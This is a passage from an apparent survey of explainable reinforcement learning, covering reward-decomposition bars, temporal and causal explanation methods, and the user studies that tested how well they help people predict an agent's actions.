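More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. At one of these decisions, a control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to consider the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and each enemy's health, and chose the wrong target. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

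The journal version adds an analysis of how people made their predictions. Participants with bars often imagined the next set of bars and chose the attack that they thought would have the tallest bar. Those who saw only bars referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. The researchers suspect that this group spent too much of its limited time looking at the bars and too little on the map.

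### Reading an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave people a task better suited to reward bars. Participants compared two reward types, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and judged which one an agent valued more or whether it valued them equally. One study used a highway simulation and had 127 participants after screening, and the other used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and had 159.

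The researchers combined the bars with summaries of the agent's behaviour. Some summaries used HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects the moments when the choice of action matters most. In the highway study, for example, these were the moments with the largest gap between the best and the worst Q-value. Simpler summaries used moments chosen at random. Participants without bars watched short videos of the selected moments, while participants with bars saw still images alongside the bars. The bars covered every available action in the highway study, but only the chosen action in Ms. Pac-Man.

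| Change to the explanation | Highway p-value | Ms. Pac-Man p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and images instead of videos, random moments | .014 | < .001 |
| Bars and images instead of videos, HIGHLIGHTS moments | .018 | < .001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments instead of random ones, videos only | Not significant | .002 |

The bars improved people's judgements in both studies, even though participants who saw them did not see the videos. Among people who had bars, choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS did not significantly improve results, though it may have helped when two priorities were close. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars and random moments, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS videos and 18% with random videos. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap, so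 the benefit of adding HIGHLIGHTS is uncertain.

The result for bars is less surprising given how the researchers scored answers in Ms. Pac-Man. They judged correctness from each agent's Q-values and actions, and the bars displayed the same Q-values. Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have been too well suited to the task. They also trained their agents with HRA, whose components can be inaccurate estimates of the rewards the agent will go on to collect. The agents chose actions by adding up the values in the bars, so the studies show that people can read an agent's priorities from those values, but not that people learned what would happen next.

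*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added a view of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The program makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its usual policy for seven more steps, and shows the result beside what the agent actually did. In two studies with driving agents, people who saw both the bars and these alternative outcomes judged the agents' preferences better than people who saw only one. The bars show the size of each expected gain and loss, and the alternative outcome adds an example of what the other choice could lead to.

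*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related explanation, which described the total reward an agent expected at each of the next 40 steps instead of showing a bar for each reward type. The 100 participants had to work out which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They were right 34.9% of the time with this explanation, 53.0% with videos of similar moments from the agent's training, and 22.5% with saliency maps, compared with 25% for guessing.

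Most of the advantage over guessing came from the agent that was trying to lose a life. It was the only one with negative rewards, and participants identified its goal 50.5% of the time, while their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. They could apparently use the sign of a reward but had trouble interpreting its size and frequency. Much of the benefit of reward bars may therefore come from their names, because someone who sees a tall bar for eating blue ghosts doesn't have to infer the goal from numbers.

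Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether an explanation had helped them. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation or how easy it made the task. In the studies by Septon and colleagues, people were better at judging agents with bars than with videos, but were no more confident or satisfied.

None of these studies showed people an RDX or an MSX. Participants who had bars for several actions saw the full values and had to compare them themselves. A short MSX might have saved the strategy game's players some of the work of reading 24 bars, but it would also have hidden some values, perhaps including those that revealed the agent's paranoia.

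### What the robot's bars establish

At the junction, the bars show the trade-off as the robot estimates it. The robot gives up 2.0 in delivery reward and accepts 0.8 in lateness penalties to avoid 4.4 in penalties for stranding, battery wear and energy use. It chooses actions by comparing the totals of these values, so the bars show the actual basis of its choice. The bars for the agent in the strategy game were also faithful, because the agent acted on the penalty it expected for harming allies, even though it had overestimated that penalty.

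The bars show the robot's estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose the true stranding value of delivering is −1.3 instead of −3.0, perhaps because the robot trained with an old battery that drained faster. Delivering would then be worth 4.3, slightly more than charging, so the robot would be making a mistake, but the stranding bar would still show −3.0. To find the error, an engineer could have the robot deliver from many similar junctions, let it follow its usual policy afterwards, and compare the average discounted stranding penalty with the bar.

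The bars also don't show what an estimate is based on, such as whether the −3.0 came from the battery gauge or a red light on the charger.

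## What reward components leave out: timing, causes in the state, and types nobody wrote down

The stranding bar of −3.0 doesn't show what the estimate is based on or when the robot expects to run out of charge. The bar also wouldn't exist if the engineers hadn't listed stranding as a separate type of reward. Researchers have proposed a method for each of these gaps, but some of the methods explain the network that chose the action, and others explain a new network beside it.

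### When the rewards arrive

Suppose the robot can deliver two small parcels soon or one large parcel later. With γ = 0.9, both plans have the same Q-value:

| Plan | Reward now | After one step | After two steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small parcels | 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 + 3.6 = 8.1 |
| One large parcel | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8.1 |

All of this reward belongs to the parcel component, so a reward difference explanation would show a difference of 0. An engineer who knows that the robot often breaks down might still prefer the first plan.

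*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD). The Q-network outputs a list for each action instead of a single number. The list contains the discounted reward the agent expects at each of the next N steps, and a last entry for all later reward. With N = 3, the lists for the two plans are (4.5, 3.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 8.1, 0). The entries add up to the Q-value, and the agent still picks the action with the highest total.

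The algorithm builds the training target by shifting the next state's list along by one place. Suppose N = 2, the discount factor is 0.9, the robot receives a reward of −1, and the best action in the next state has the list (0, 5, 2). The target is (−1, 0.9 × 0, 0.9 × (5 + 2)) = (−1, 0, 6.3). Towers and colleagues found that training on the total alone did not produce correct entries, presumably because many different lists have the same total. For long tasks, one entry can cover several steps, which keeps the list short but makes the timing less exact.

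They retrained existing DQN agents for three Atari games instead of starting from scratch. Each new network learned first from the recorded experience of the existing agent, its teacher, and then from its own play, with an extra loss for departing from the teacher's choices. The table gives scores for one setting, N = 25.

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
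| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Because the retrained agents had more training, the table is better evidence that TRD does no harm than that it helps. Training ran about 10% slower.

The lists show patterns that can't be seen in a Q-value. A Space Invaders agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, about as often as it could hit an alien. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a similar reward slightly sooner, and after that the two lists were almost the same, so the choice affected when the agent would score but had no lasting effect on how much.

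A TRD agent chooses actions by the sum of its list of expected rewards, so the list is as directly tied to the decision as reward components are. But the list comes from the retrained agent, so an engineer who uses it to explain something the original agent did is relying on predictions from a close imitation.

### Predicting events instead of rewards

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the trained policy unchanged and train separate predictors, which they call explainers. An explainer predicts the average value of some outcome *o* at each future step *h*:

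O_h(s, a) = E[ o at step h, after taking a in s and then following π ]

If the outcome is a yes-or-no event such as refuelling, O_h is the probability that it happens at that step. The explainer learns the expected total up to each step and subtracts each total from the next. Without discounting, if the expected number of refuels is 0.20 up to step 4 and 0.65 up to step 5, the probability of refuelling at step 5 is 0.45. Learning totals lets the explainer use exploration data, so it can also cover actions that the policy rejects.

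Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a taxi problem much like the delivery robot's. A taxi earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel. Every move uses one unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. The researchers compared a taxi that had 10 units of fuel with one that had 9. With 10 units, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9, it would probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until step 18 or later. The explainers therefore showed the fuel level at which the policy changes its plan. They also showed that a taxi starting with 10 units might run out of fuel at step 10, and the researchers suggest that engineers could use this to adjust the penalty.

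The problem was small enough to calculate the true probabilities. The explainers' mean squared errors were all below 0.001, and Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable. But for the event "move", the largest error averaged 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it rejected. A comparison between two actions can therefore be badly wrong in a particular state even if the average error is tiny.

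Temporal Policy Decomposition is a post-hoc method in this case, because the policy never uses the explainers' predictions. These predictions describe what is likely to happen, which may differ from the agent's own estimates. If the delivery robot overestimated the risk of stranding, an accurate explainer would predict the true, lower risk, and the engineer would not see the mistaken estimate that made the robot charge.

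### Which part of the state a component depends on

An engineer could draw a saliency map for each component's Q-value to see what that value depends on, but the map can be misleading. In the Atari game Gopher, a farmer earns a reward of 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* shows a map for the hole-filling component that highlights the scoreboard, which changes only because of the reward.

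The method in that paper learns a mask for each component. An encoder turns the image into features, and the mask multiplies each feature by a weight, which is close to 0 if the component can do without it. Training combines four objectives:

- The features should stay the same when something irrelevant changes. The researchers had to decide what was irrelevant, and in the Atari games they chose the displayed score.
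- The masked features should be sufficient to predict the reward.
- Each mask should let through as little as possible.
- The features behind different masks should share as little information as possible.

The method has two versions. In R-Mask, the masked features predict the immediate reward, while the Q-networks still read the full state. In Q-Mask, each Q-network receives only the masked features for its own component, so the mask affects which action the agent chooses.

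With R-Mask, the agent chose the same action from the masked features as from the full state 84.6% of the time in Gopher and 65.8% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the last two objectives, agreement in Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88.2%, but the masks kept 93% of the state instead of 44% and explained very little.

Q-Mask is more faithful by construction, but it was harder to train. Its average return in Ms. Pac-Man was 19.8, compared with 27.9 for R-Mask, and in Gopher its masks were less distinct and included irrelevant objects. It did better in Monster-Treasure, a small grid where the agent should find a treasure and avoid a monster. The researchers knew the correct masks there, and Q-Mask deviated from them by 0.51 on average, compared with 1.91 for R-Mask. They consider a deviation below 1 good.

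For the delivery robot, a Q-Mask that blocked all information about the red light would prove that the light had not affected the stranding value, but an R-Mask that did the same would prove much less. The robot receives the stranding penalty when its battery is empty, so the battery level may be enough to predict the penalty. The stranding *value* at the junction, many steps earlier, also depends on the distance to the customer. An R-Mask could correctly leave out that distance even though it is one of the main causes of the −3.0.

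### Reward types that the agent has to find

Sometimes a reward function's code computes separate components but returns only their total. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite such code so that it returns each component separately, and then splits the Q-value both by component and by time. If nobody has the code, the agent has to learn the components from the total.

A learned split must add up to the reward, but this requirement rules out very little. An agent could give half the reward to each of two components, or all of it to one. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for components that an agent can collect separately, without also collecting the others. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns two or three components, a number set by hand. Its method outperformed Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on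 the games tested.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD²*, look at the state instead. Each component should depend on few features, and each should depend on something that the others don't. As in Causal State Distillation, which came later, every component has a mask. If m_i,l is the weight that component *i*'s mask gives to feature *l*, the three losses are:

L_sum = (r − Σ_i r_i)²

L_mini = Σ_i log Σ_l m_i,l

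L_div = −Σ_{i≠j} log Σ_l max(0, m_i,l − m_j,l)

L_sum makes the components add up to the reward, L_mini keeps the masks small, and L_div favours masks that differ. If one mask gives the battery reading a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the difference of 0.8 counts towards L_div. Two identical masks would add nothing to L_div, which rules out splitting the reward in half between them.

In their version of Monster-Treasure, the agent earned 2 for the treasure and lost 2 for hitting the monster, and RD² received only the total reward.

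| Event | True treasure and monster rewards | Learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Finds treasure | 2, 0 | 1.85, 0.13 |
| Hits monster | 0, −2 | −0.14, −1.86 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0.11, −0.15 |
| Both at once | 2, −2 | 1.92, −1.84 |

The last two rows both total 0, yet RD² distinguished them. Its masks also converged on the right coordinates, which were the agent's and the treasure's for one component and the agent's and the monster's for the other.

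The separation was less clean in Gopher. When the farmer caught the gopher and earned 0.8, one component received 0.61 and the other 0.21. The agents chose actions by adding up Q-values learned from the components, and Lin, Yang and colleagues report that these agents learned faster than Rainbow on the Atari games the researchers selected. The learned values therefore affect which action the agent takes, but the components' names have no effect. The program produces only "component 1" and "component 2", which could be swapped without changing how well the losses are satisfied. A person has to look at saliency maps and rewards to decide that one of them is about gophers.

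Some components may have no suitable name, because the losses favor compact splits rather than meaningful ones. Suppose the robot's penalties for stranding and battery wear both depended only on the battery reading. Nothing in the losses would make RD² separate them, although an engineer would want to know which one made the robot charge. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *RD²* (2020), one reviewer called the method "dynamics-blind" because it ignores how the environment changes from one state to the next. Another asked whether it would leave the spare components empty if there were more components than sources of reward. If it didn't, a spare component could take a share of a real reward and look like a separate type, which would make the split harder to interpret.

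### Predictions that the Q-value is made from

Designers who can't split the reward may still know which future events they care about. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, ask them to choose features such as energy use or a safe landing. One network predicts the discounted total of each feature, Q_F(s, a), if the agent takes an action and then follows its policy. A second network, C, computes the Q-value from these predictions alone:

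Q(s, a) = C( Q_F(s, a) )

This embedded self-prediction (ESP) model works like a concept bottleneck whose concepts describe the agent's future instead of its present. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward components and C adds them.

The first network learns from the features that the agent observes, and the second, C, learns from the reward. While C is learning, the algorithm treats the predictions as fixed inputs, so training on the reward can't encode extra information in them. The predictions describe the agent's future behaviour and also help choose it, so they must be updated as the policy changes. Lin, Lam and Fern prove that a table-based version converges to the best policy if the features distinguish enough situations, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

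ESP uses integrated gradients to measure how much each feature mattered, because C need not be a simple sum and subtracting two lists of predictions doesn't show this. The method averages the slope of C for each feature along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's, then multiplies each average by the change in that feature.

Suppose the robot predicts two features, the chance of avoiding stranding and the points from parcels, and C has learned to multiply them.

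| | Chance of avoiding stranding | Parcel points | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.7 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Deliver | 0.325 | 8 | 2.6 |
| Contribution to the difference | +2.625 | −1.025 | +1.6 |

The chance rises by 0.375, and multiplying this by its average slope of 7, the midpoint of 6 and 8, gives a contribution of 2.625. The contributions always add up to the difference in Q-values, so a program can reduce them to a minimal sufficient explanation.

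In Lunar Lander and the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, ESP agents did as well as ordinary DQN agents over ten training runs. In Tug of War, a strategy game built on StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against its training opponent. A network with the same structure but no features to predict failed to learn, probably because its 17-number layer was too narrow without a training signal of its own. The researchers compared the agents' predictions with simulations of their behaviour and found small errors by the end of training.

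The explanations exposed faults in two agents. When the cart was near the right edge of the track, the Cart Pole agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirror-image situation, it again pushed left, towards the edge, and the explanation showed that it was responding to the pole's angle. It had not learned how dangerous the left edge was. In Tug of War, an agent facing a new opponent could afford to defend its lower base but bought almost nothing and lost. It predicted that the damage it could do in the upper lane would be worth more. Lin, Lam and Fern found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training, and they suggest training against more varied opponents.

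The agent in an ESP model uses its predictions, which is not true of the taxi's explainers. However, C is still a network that nobody can follow, and the contributions come from an analysis of it. The researchers call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the agent's preference, but many sets of numbers would pass that test. For example, crediting the robot's whole 1.6 to the chance of avoiding stranding would also be sound, but it would hide the loss of parcel points. Integrated gradients is a reasonable way to choose among these sets, but the researchers made that choice, not the agent. They left user studies to later work, so it is unknown whether the resulting bars help other people find faults.

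## Answering "why" and "why not" with a causal model of actions

An engineer can learn from reward components and predicted events what the robot stands to gain by charging, but not how charging leads to that gain. Someone who asks why the robot charged may expect an answer like "because a fuller battery lets it deliver more parcels", which connects the action to a goal through causes and effects. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, fit a causal model while an ordinary agent learns and use it to give this kind of answer to "Why this action?" and "Why not that one?"

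The causal model approach draws on psychological research, which suggests that people understand the world through causes and explain events by comparing them with what could have happened but didn't. Such comparisons are also practical, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), because an account of why something happened instead of one particular alternative takes less mental effort to follow than a complete account of why it happened.

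### Variables joined by equations

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation computes one variable from its causes:

X = F_X(causes of X)

Variables that have an equation are endogenous. Exogenous variables have none, because their values come from outside the model.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the method, uses the example of a robot that brings someone coffee. The model has six yes-or-no variables, including whether the robot has coffee, whether it is in the right place and whether it is raining. Rain is exogenous, because nothing the robot does affects it. The equation for the user's coffee is:

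user has coffee = robot has coffee AND robot is in the right place

The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. If an engineer sets "robot has coffee" to "no", the equation changes "user has coffee" to "no" as well, but setting "user has coffee" to "no" doesn't change what the robot is carrying. A correlation between the two variables would not distinguish these cases.

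The equations can therefore be used to work out counterfactuals, events that did not happen but could have, by changing one value and recalculating everything that depends on it. The actual cause of an event is a set of values without which the event would not have occurred in some alternative situation. For example, the user got coffee because the robot had coffee and was in the right place. An explanation contains only the causes that the listener doesn't already know. Someone who can see the robot beside the desk only needs to be told that it had coffee.

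### Arrows that depend on the action

Madumal and colleagues extend this to agents with the action influence model, in which each arrow carries the label of the action that activates it. A variable has a separate equation for each action, or set of actions, that can affect it:

X = F_X,A(causes of X when the agent takes action A)

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) illustrates the difference between an ordinary structural causal model and an action influence model with a vacuum cleaner that can move left, move right or suck up dirt in a world of two squares. The vacuum cleaner's position affects whether a square becomes clean only when the action is to suck. An ordinary structural causal model treats the action as another variable and has the same arrows for every action. An action influence model is like a collection of structural causal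 models, one for each action.

The variables at the ends of the chains, with no outgoing arrows, are the reward variables. They represent what the agent is trying to achieve.

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train an army and attack an enemy. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit and attack. The graph has nine variables:

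- the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks
- the enemy's location
- the number, health and location of the agent's own military units
- the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed, which are the reward variables

An arrow labelled "build supply depot" runs from workers to supply depots. Arrows labelled "train an offensive unit" run from supply depots and from barracks to the number of military units, because both affect how many units the agent can have. More arrows run from military units to destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

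### From a drawing to an explanation

The method has three phases. In the first, a person who knows the task draws the causal graph, which needs to show only which variables affect which, not how strongly. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify these directions by hand much more easily than they can model the whole environment, and can test them against data. They also list the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness. Later researchers tried to remove this need by learning the graph from data.

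In phase two, a program learns the equations while the agent trains. It draws random samples from a replay buffer of the agent's past steps, and each sample updates only the equations for the action taken. If the agent built a supply depot, for example, the program adjusts the equation that predicts supply depots from workers. Madumal and colleagues tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks for the equations.

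In phase three, the program answers a question by setting every variable to its current value, finding the variable that the action changes directly, and following the arrows to the reward variables.

A **complete explanation** contains every variable on this chain and its value. For building a supply depot, the variables are supply depots, military units, destroyed units and destroyed buildings.

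A **minimally complete explanation** leaves out the middle of a long chain. It keeps the variable the action changes directly, which is the immediate reason for the action. It also keeps the reward variables and the variables just before them, because a reward alone is only a number. If a chain runs from *a* through *b*, *c* and *d* to a reward, the explanation keeps *a*, *d* and the reward. The supply depot chain has only one variable between the depots and the rewards, so its complete and minimally complete explanations are the same.

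A **minimally complete contrastive explanation** answers a "why not" question. The program compares the minimally complete explanation for the chosen action with one for the rejected action, whose values it calculates for a counterfactual situation. It keeps the variables whose values differ and adds the reward variables of the chosen action.

### "Why not build barracks?"

Suppose the StarCraft II agent builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The rejected action has its own chain, from barracks through military units to destroyed units and buildings. Madumal and colleagues give these values for the two situations:

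| Variable | Actual | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Military units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs. The program inserts this variable and the reward variables into a sentence template. The answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

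Madumal and colleagues describe the counterfactual values as the best conditions for choosing the rejected action. Under this description, building barracks would be the right choice if the agent had three supply depots, but it has only one. In their formal definition, however, the counterfactual values are calculated by starting from the current values and using the equations to simulate building barracks. This should raise the number of barracks, not the number of supply depots, so the example fits the informal description better. Anyone reproducing the method has to decide which version to use.

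The numbers also don't show that more supply depots would help. In both columns, the agent has 22 military units and has destroyed the same number of enemies. The answer links supply depots to victory because a person drew arrows connecting them, not because the model predicted an improvement.

### Why the robot charged instead of delivering

An engineer could draw a small action influence model for the delivery robot. Charging adds 60 percentage points to the battery, up to a full charge, and a delivery uses 20. The number of further deliveries the robot can make is the remaining battery divided by 20, rounded down. The reward variable is the total number of deliveries before the next charge. With 30% of its battery left, the robot has these prospects:

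| Variable | Charge | Deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Battery afterwards | 30 + 60 = 90% | 30 − 20 = 10% |
| Deliveries made now | 0 | 1 |
| Further deliveries possible | 90 ÷ 20, rounded down = 4 | 10 ÷ 20, rounded down = 0 |
| Total deliveries | 4 | 1 |

The answer to "Why charge?" follows the chain from the battery to the deliveries. Charging raises the battery to 90%, which is enough for four deliveries. If the engineer had put "driving range" between the battery and the number of further deliveries, a complete explanation would include it, but a minimally complete one would not.

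The answer to "Why not deliver?" compares the two columns. Delivering now would leave the battery at 10%, so the robot would make only one delivery, whereas charging allows four. A customer could understand this answer without knowing what a Q-value is, and an engineer could check it by measuring the battery after charging and counting the deliveries that follow.

### Predicting the agent's next action

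Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict what an agent would do next. They reasoned that a model that could not do this would be of little use to a person. For each equation, the program predicts the next value of a variable and measures how far it is from the present value. It then predicts that the agent will take the action belonging to the equation with the largest difference. This method assumes that a well-trained agent takes the action with the biggest impact, which the researchers acknowledge is an approximation.

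When the robot's battery is at 30%, the charging equation predicts a change of 60 points and the delivery equation a change of 20, so the program correctly predicts charging. At 70%, charging would still cause the larger change, 30 points against 20. The program would predict charging again even if the robot always delivers at that level, because it compares only the sizes of the changes and does not use the robot's policy.

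The researchers ran the test in StarCraft II and five standard benchmark tasks, each with an agent trained by a different algorithm. The table shows how often the prediction matched the agent's action over 100 episodes after training.

| Task | Number of actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| Cart Pole | 2 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
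| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

Linear regression was usually good enough, and fitting it took less than 0.15 seconds in every task. Madumal and colleagues attribute the high accuracy in StarCraft II to the game's clear causal structure. The causal model can't accurately handle the continuous actions in BipedalWalker, a task with a two-legged walking robot.

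Madumal and colleagues consider these results reasonable, while *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls the accuracy of the structural equations poor. The percentages are hard to judge because the researchers don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the most common action. If an agent takes the same action most of the time, that guess will usually be right without any causal model.

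### A study with 120 people

Madumal and colleagues then tested whether the explanations helped people understand the StarCraft II agent. They recruited 120 participants online and divided them evenly among four groups. The first group saw causal explanations from the model described above. The second saw a more detailed version, whose graph included the game's smallest individual actions. The third saw "relevant variable" explanations, which state that an action is likely to increase a certain variable, in a format from Khan, Poupart and Black. The fourth saw only videos of the game.

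Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about any action. Each answer was a sentence with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. Afterwards they watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, so the maximum score was 16.

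| Explanation | Mean score | p-value against no explanation | p-value against relevant variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | .006 | .034 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | .097 | .316 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | .930 | – |
| None | 8.53 | – | .930 |

People given causal explanations did significantly better than people given relevant variables or no explanation, but the benefit was modest. When "I don't know" earned no points, the mean scores were 10.90 with causal explanations and 8.47 with no explanation, or about 5.5 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight. People given a more detailed version of the causal explanations scored slightly lower and did not differ significantly from any other group.

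Four of the eight clips showed behaviour that participants could explain with a causal chain they had already seen. The other four required them to combine chains from different clips, and participants did slightly worse on these. Scores were not significantly related to participants' experience with StarCraft II or, among people with causal explanations, to the number of questions they asked.

The study used the task where the equations predicted the agent best, so the result may not carry over to tasks like BipedalWalker. The researchers also point out that they assumed linear relationships between only nine variables.

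A later test gave weaker support. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 90 people predicted actions in three scenarios built with StarCraft II, and each person saw a different type of explanation in each scenario. The table compares predictions made with causal explanations from an action influence model to predictions made without any explanation.

| Scenario | Correct with causal explanations | Correct without explanations | p-value |
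|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 53% | 38% | .019 |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 71% | 62% | .130 |
| Building together with the agent | 50% | 46% | .518 |

In the last scenario, participants chose their own next action to help the agent instead of predicting what the agent would do next. Causal explanations did better in all three scenarios, but the difference was significant only in the fight scenario, which was closest to the original study. Even there, a test that compared participants' scores instead of pooling all their answers gave a p-value of .056.

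In the 120-person study, participants given causal explanations rated them significantly higher for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction than participants given relevant variables rated theirs, but the two groups' ratings of how well they understood did not differ significantly. Causal explanations also did not significantly increase trust, which the researchers measured by asking whether the agent seemed predictable, reliable and safe, and whether participants had confidence in it. The researchers suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, an explanation that increased trust would have misled people.

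### A good reason that may not be the agent's

The main objection to the method is that the policy never uses the causal model. The model's equations describe how actions affect the game, not how the agent chooses between them. The StarCraft II agent chose its actions with an actor-critic algorithm and would have played the same way without the equations.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* accepts this objection. It states that the equations model the environment and not the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea instead of why the agent chose it. The same paper also trained a small decision tree on each agent's choices to approximate its policy. In all six tasks, the tree predicted the agent's actions more accurately than the best set of causal equations. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 88.7% in Mountain Car, but by less than one percentage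 point in Lunar Lander.

A causal explanation can be true and still give the wrong reason for an action. According to the delivery robot's causal model, charging allows four deliveries instead of one. But in its reward difference explanation, charging lowered the expected delivery reward by 2.0, so the robot charged to avoid stranding and battery wear, not to deliver more parcels. The two accounts can both be correct because the causal model counts only deliveries before the next charge, while the Q-value includes deliveries after future charges and discounts later ones.

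An oversized docking bonus would be even harder to detect. A robot that charges to collect the bonus and one that charges to keep working have the same battery and drain it at the same rate, so they have the same causal model. At 30% battery, both would give the answer about four deliveries. The template makes the problem worse by presenting the chosen action as more desirable even if the agent has made a mistake.

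Researchers disagree about whether such a causal model is part of the agent. Heuillet and colleagues classify it as a transparent method because it is learned together with the policy, while Puiutta and Veith classify it as post-hoc. It is readable by design in the sense that its variables have clear meanings from the start and it is trained alongside the agent. But unlike a concept bottleneck or a decomposed Q-value, it plays no part in turning the agent's observations into actions.

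The arrangement is still in use. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that learns a structural causal model of the environment alongside the policy and uses it to explain actions. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) argues that attaching actions to arrows works badly in games with many units. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base would appear whenever they destroy it, so a person would learn little from the arrow that they couldn't learn by watching the game. The paper's own graphs connect features of the game without attaching actions, but it makes no stronger claim about the agent's reasons and describes the graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning.

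*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) applies structural causal models to the agent's own decision process. The models' variables include the rewards, the probabilities of moving between states and the values of states, and their equations are those a planning program solves to find its policy. An engineer could change the docking bonus in such a model, recalculate the values and see whether the robot would still charge. The resulting explanation concerns the decision itself, but it requires access to that calculation. A deep reinforcement learning agent like the one in the StarCraft II study has no explicit table of probabilities and rewards, only a network trained by experience. Nashed and colleagues suggest approximations for such agents, but their exact results apply to restricted kinds of decision problem, such as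 those with a fixed number of steps.

Another way to close the gap is to have the agent use the causal model when it learns or acts. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that maintain a causal model of their environment and use it to make decisions. Yu and colleagues consider the original action influence models too inaccurate for training a policy.

### Whether an approximate model is enough

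The agents that Madumal and colleagues study learn without a model of the environment, so they have no model for predicting what would have happened if they had acted differently. Learning a full model is difficult. Madumal and colleagues argue that with the graph already in place, approximate equations can be "good enough" to give counterfactual explanations.

The robot's equations partly support this. The number of further deliveries rises in steps as the battery fills, but linear regression can only fit a straight line. With battery levels spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the best line gives 3.9 further deliveries at 90% and 0.1 at 10%, close enough to the correct values of 4 and 0 to explain why the robot charged. The line is less accurate near a step. It gives 1.5 deliveries at 39% and 1.6 at 41%, where the correct values are 1 and 2, so this model could not explain why the robot would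 charge at 39% but not at 41%.

But the defence concerns how accurately the equations describe the world, and the objection would apply even if they were perfect. Using the equations to explain the agent's choice requires assuming that the agent does what is best for its goal. The 94.7% accuracy in StarCraft II suggests that a rule based on the equations often predicts the agent's action there. The assumption is least reliable when an agent has learned something wrong, which is often when an engineer most needs an explanation.

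The model can still give the engineer a clue in such cases. With a full battery, the robot can make five deliveries whether or not it docks first. If it docks anyway, the causal model contains no good reason for the choice, and the engineer should look for one in the reward function or the policy.

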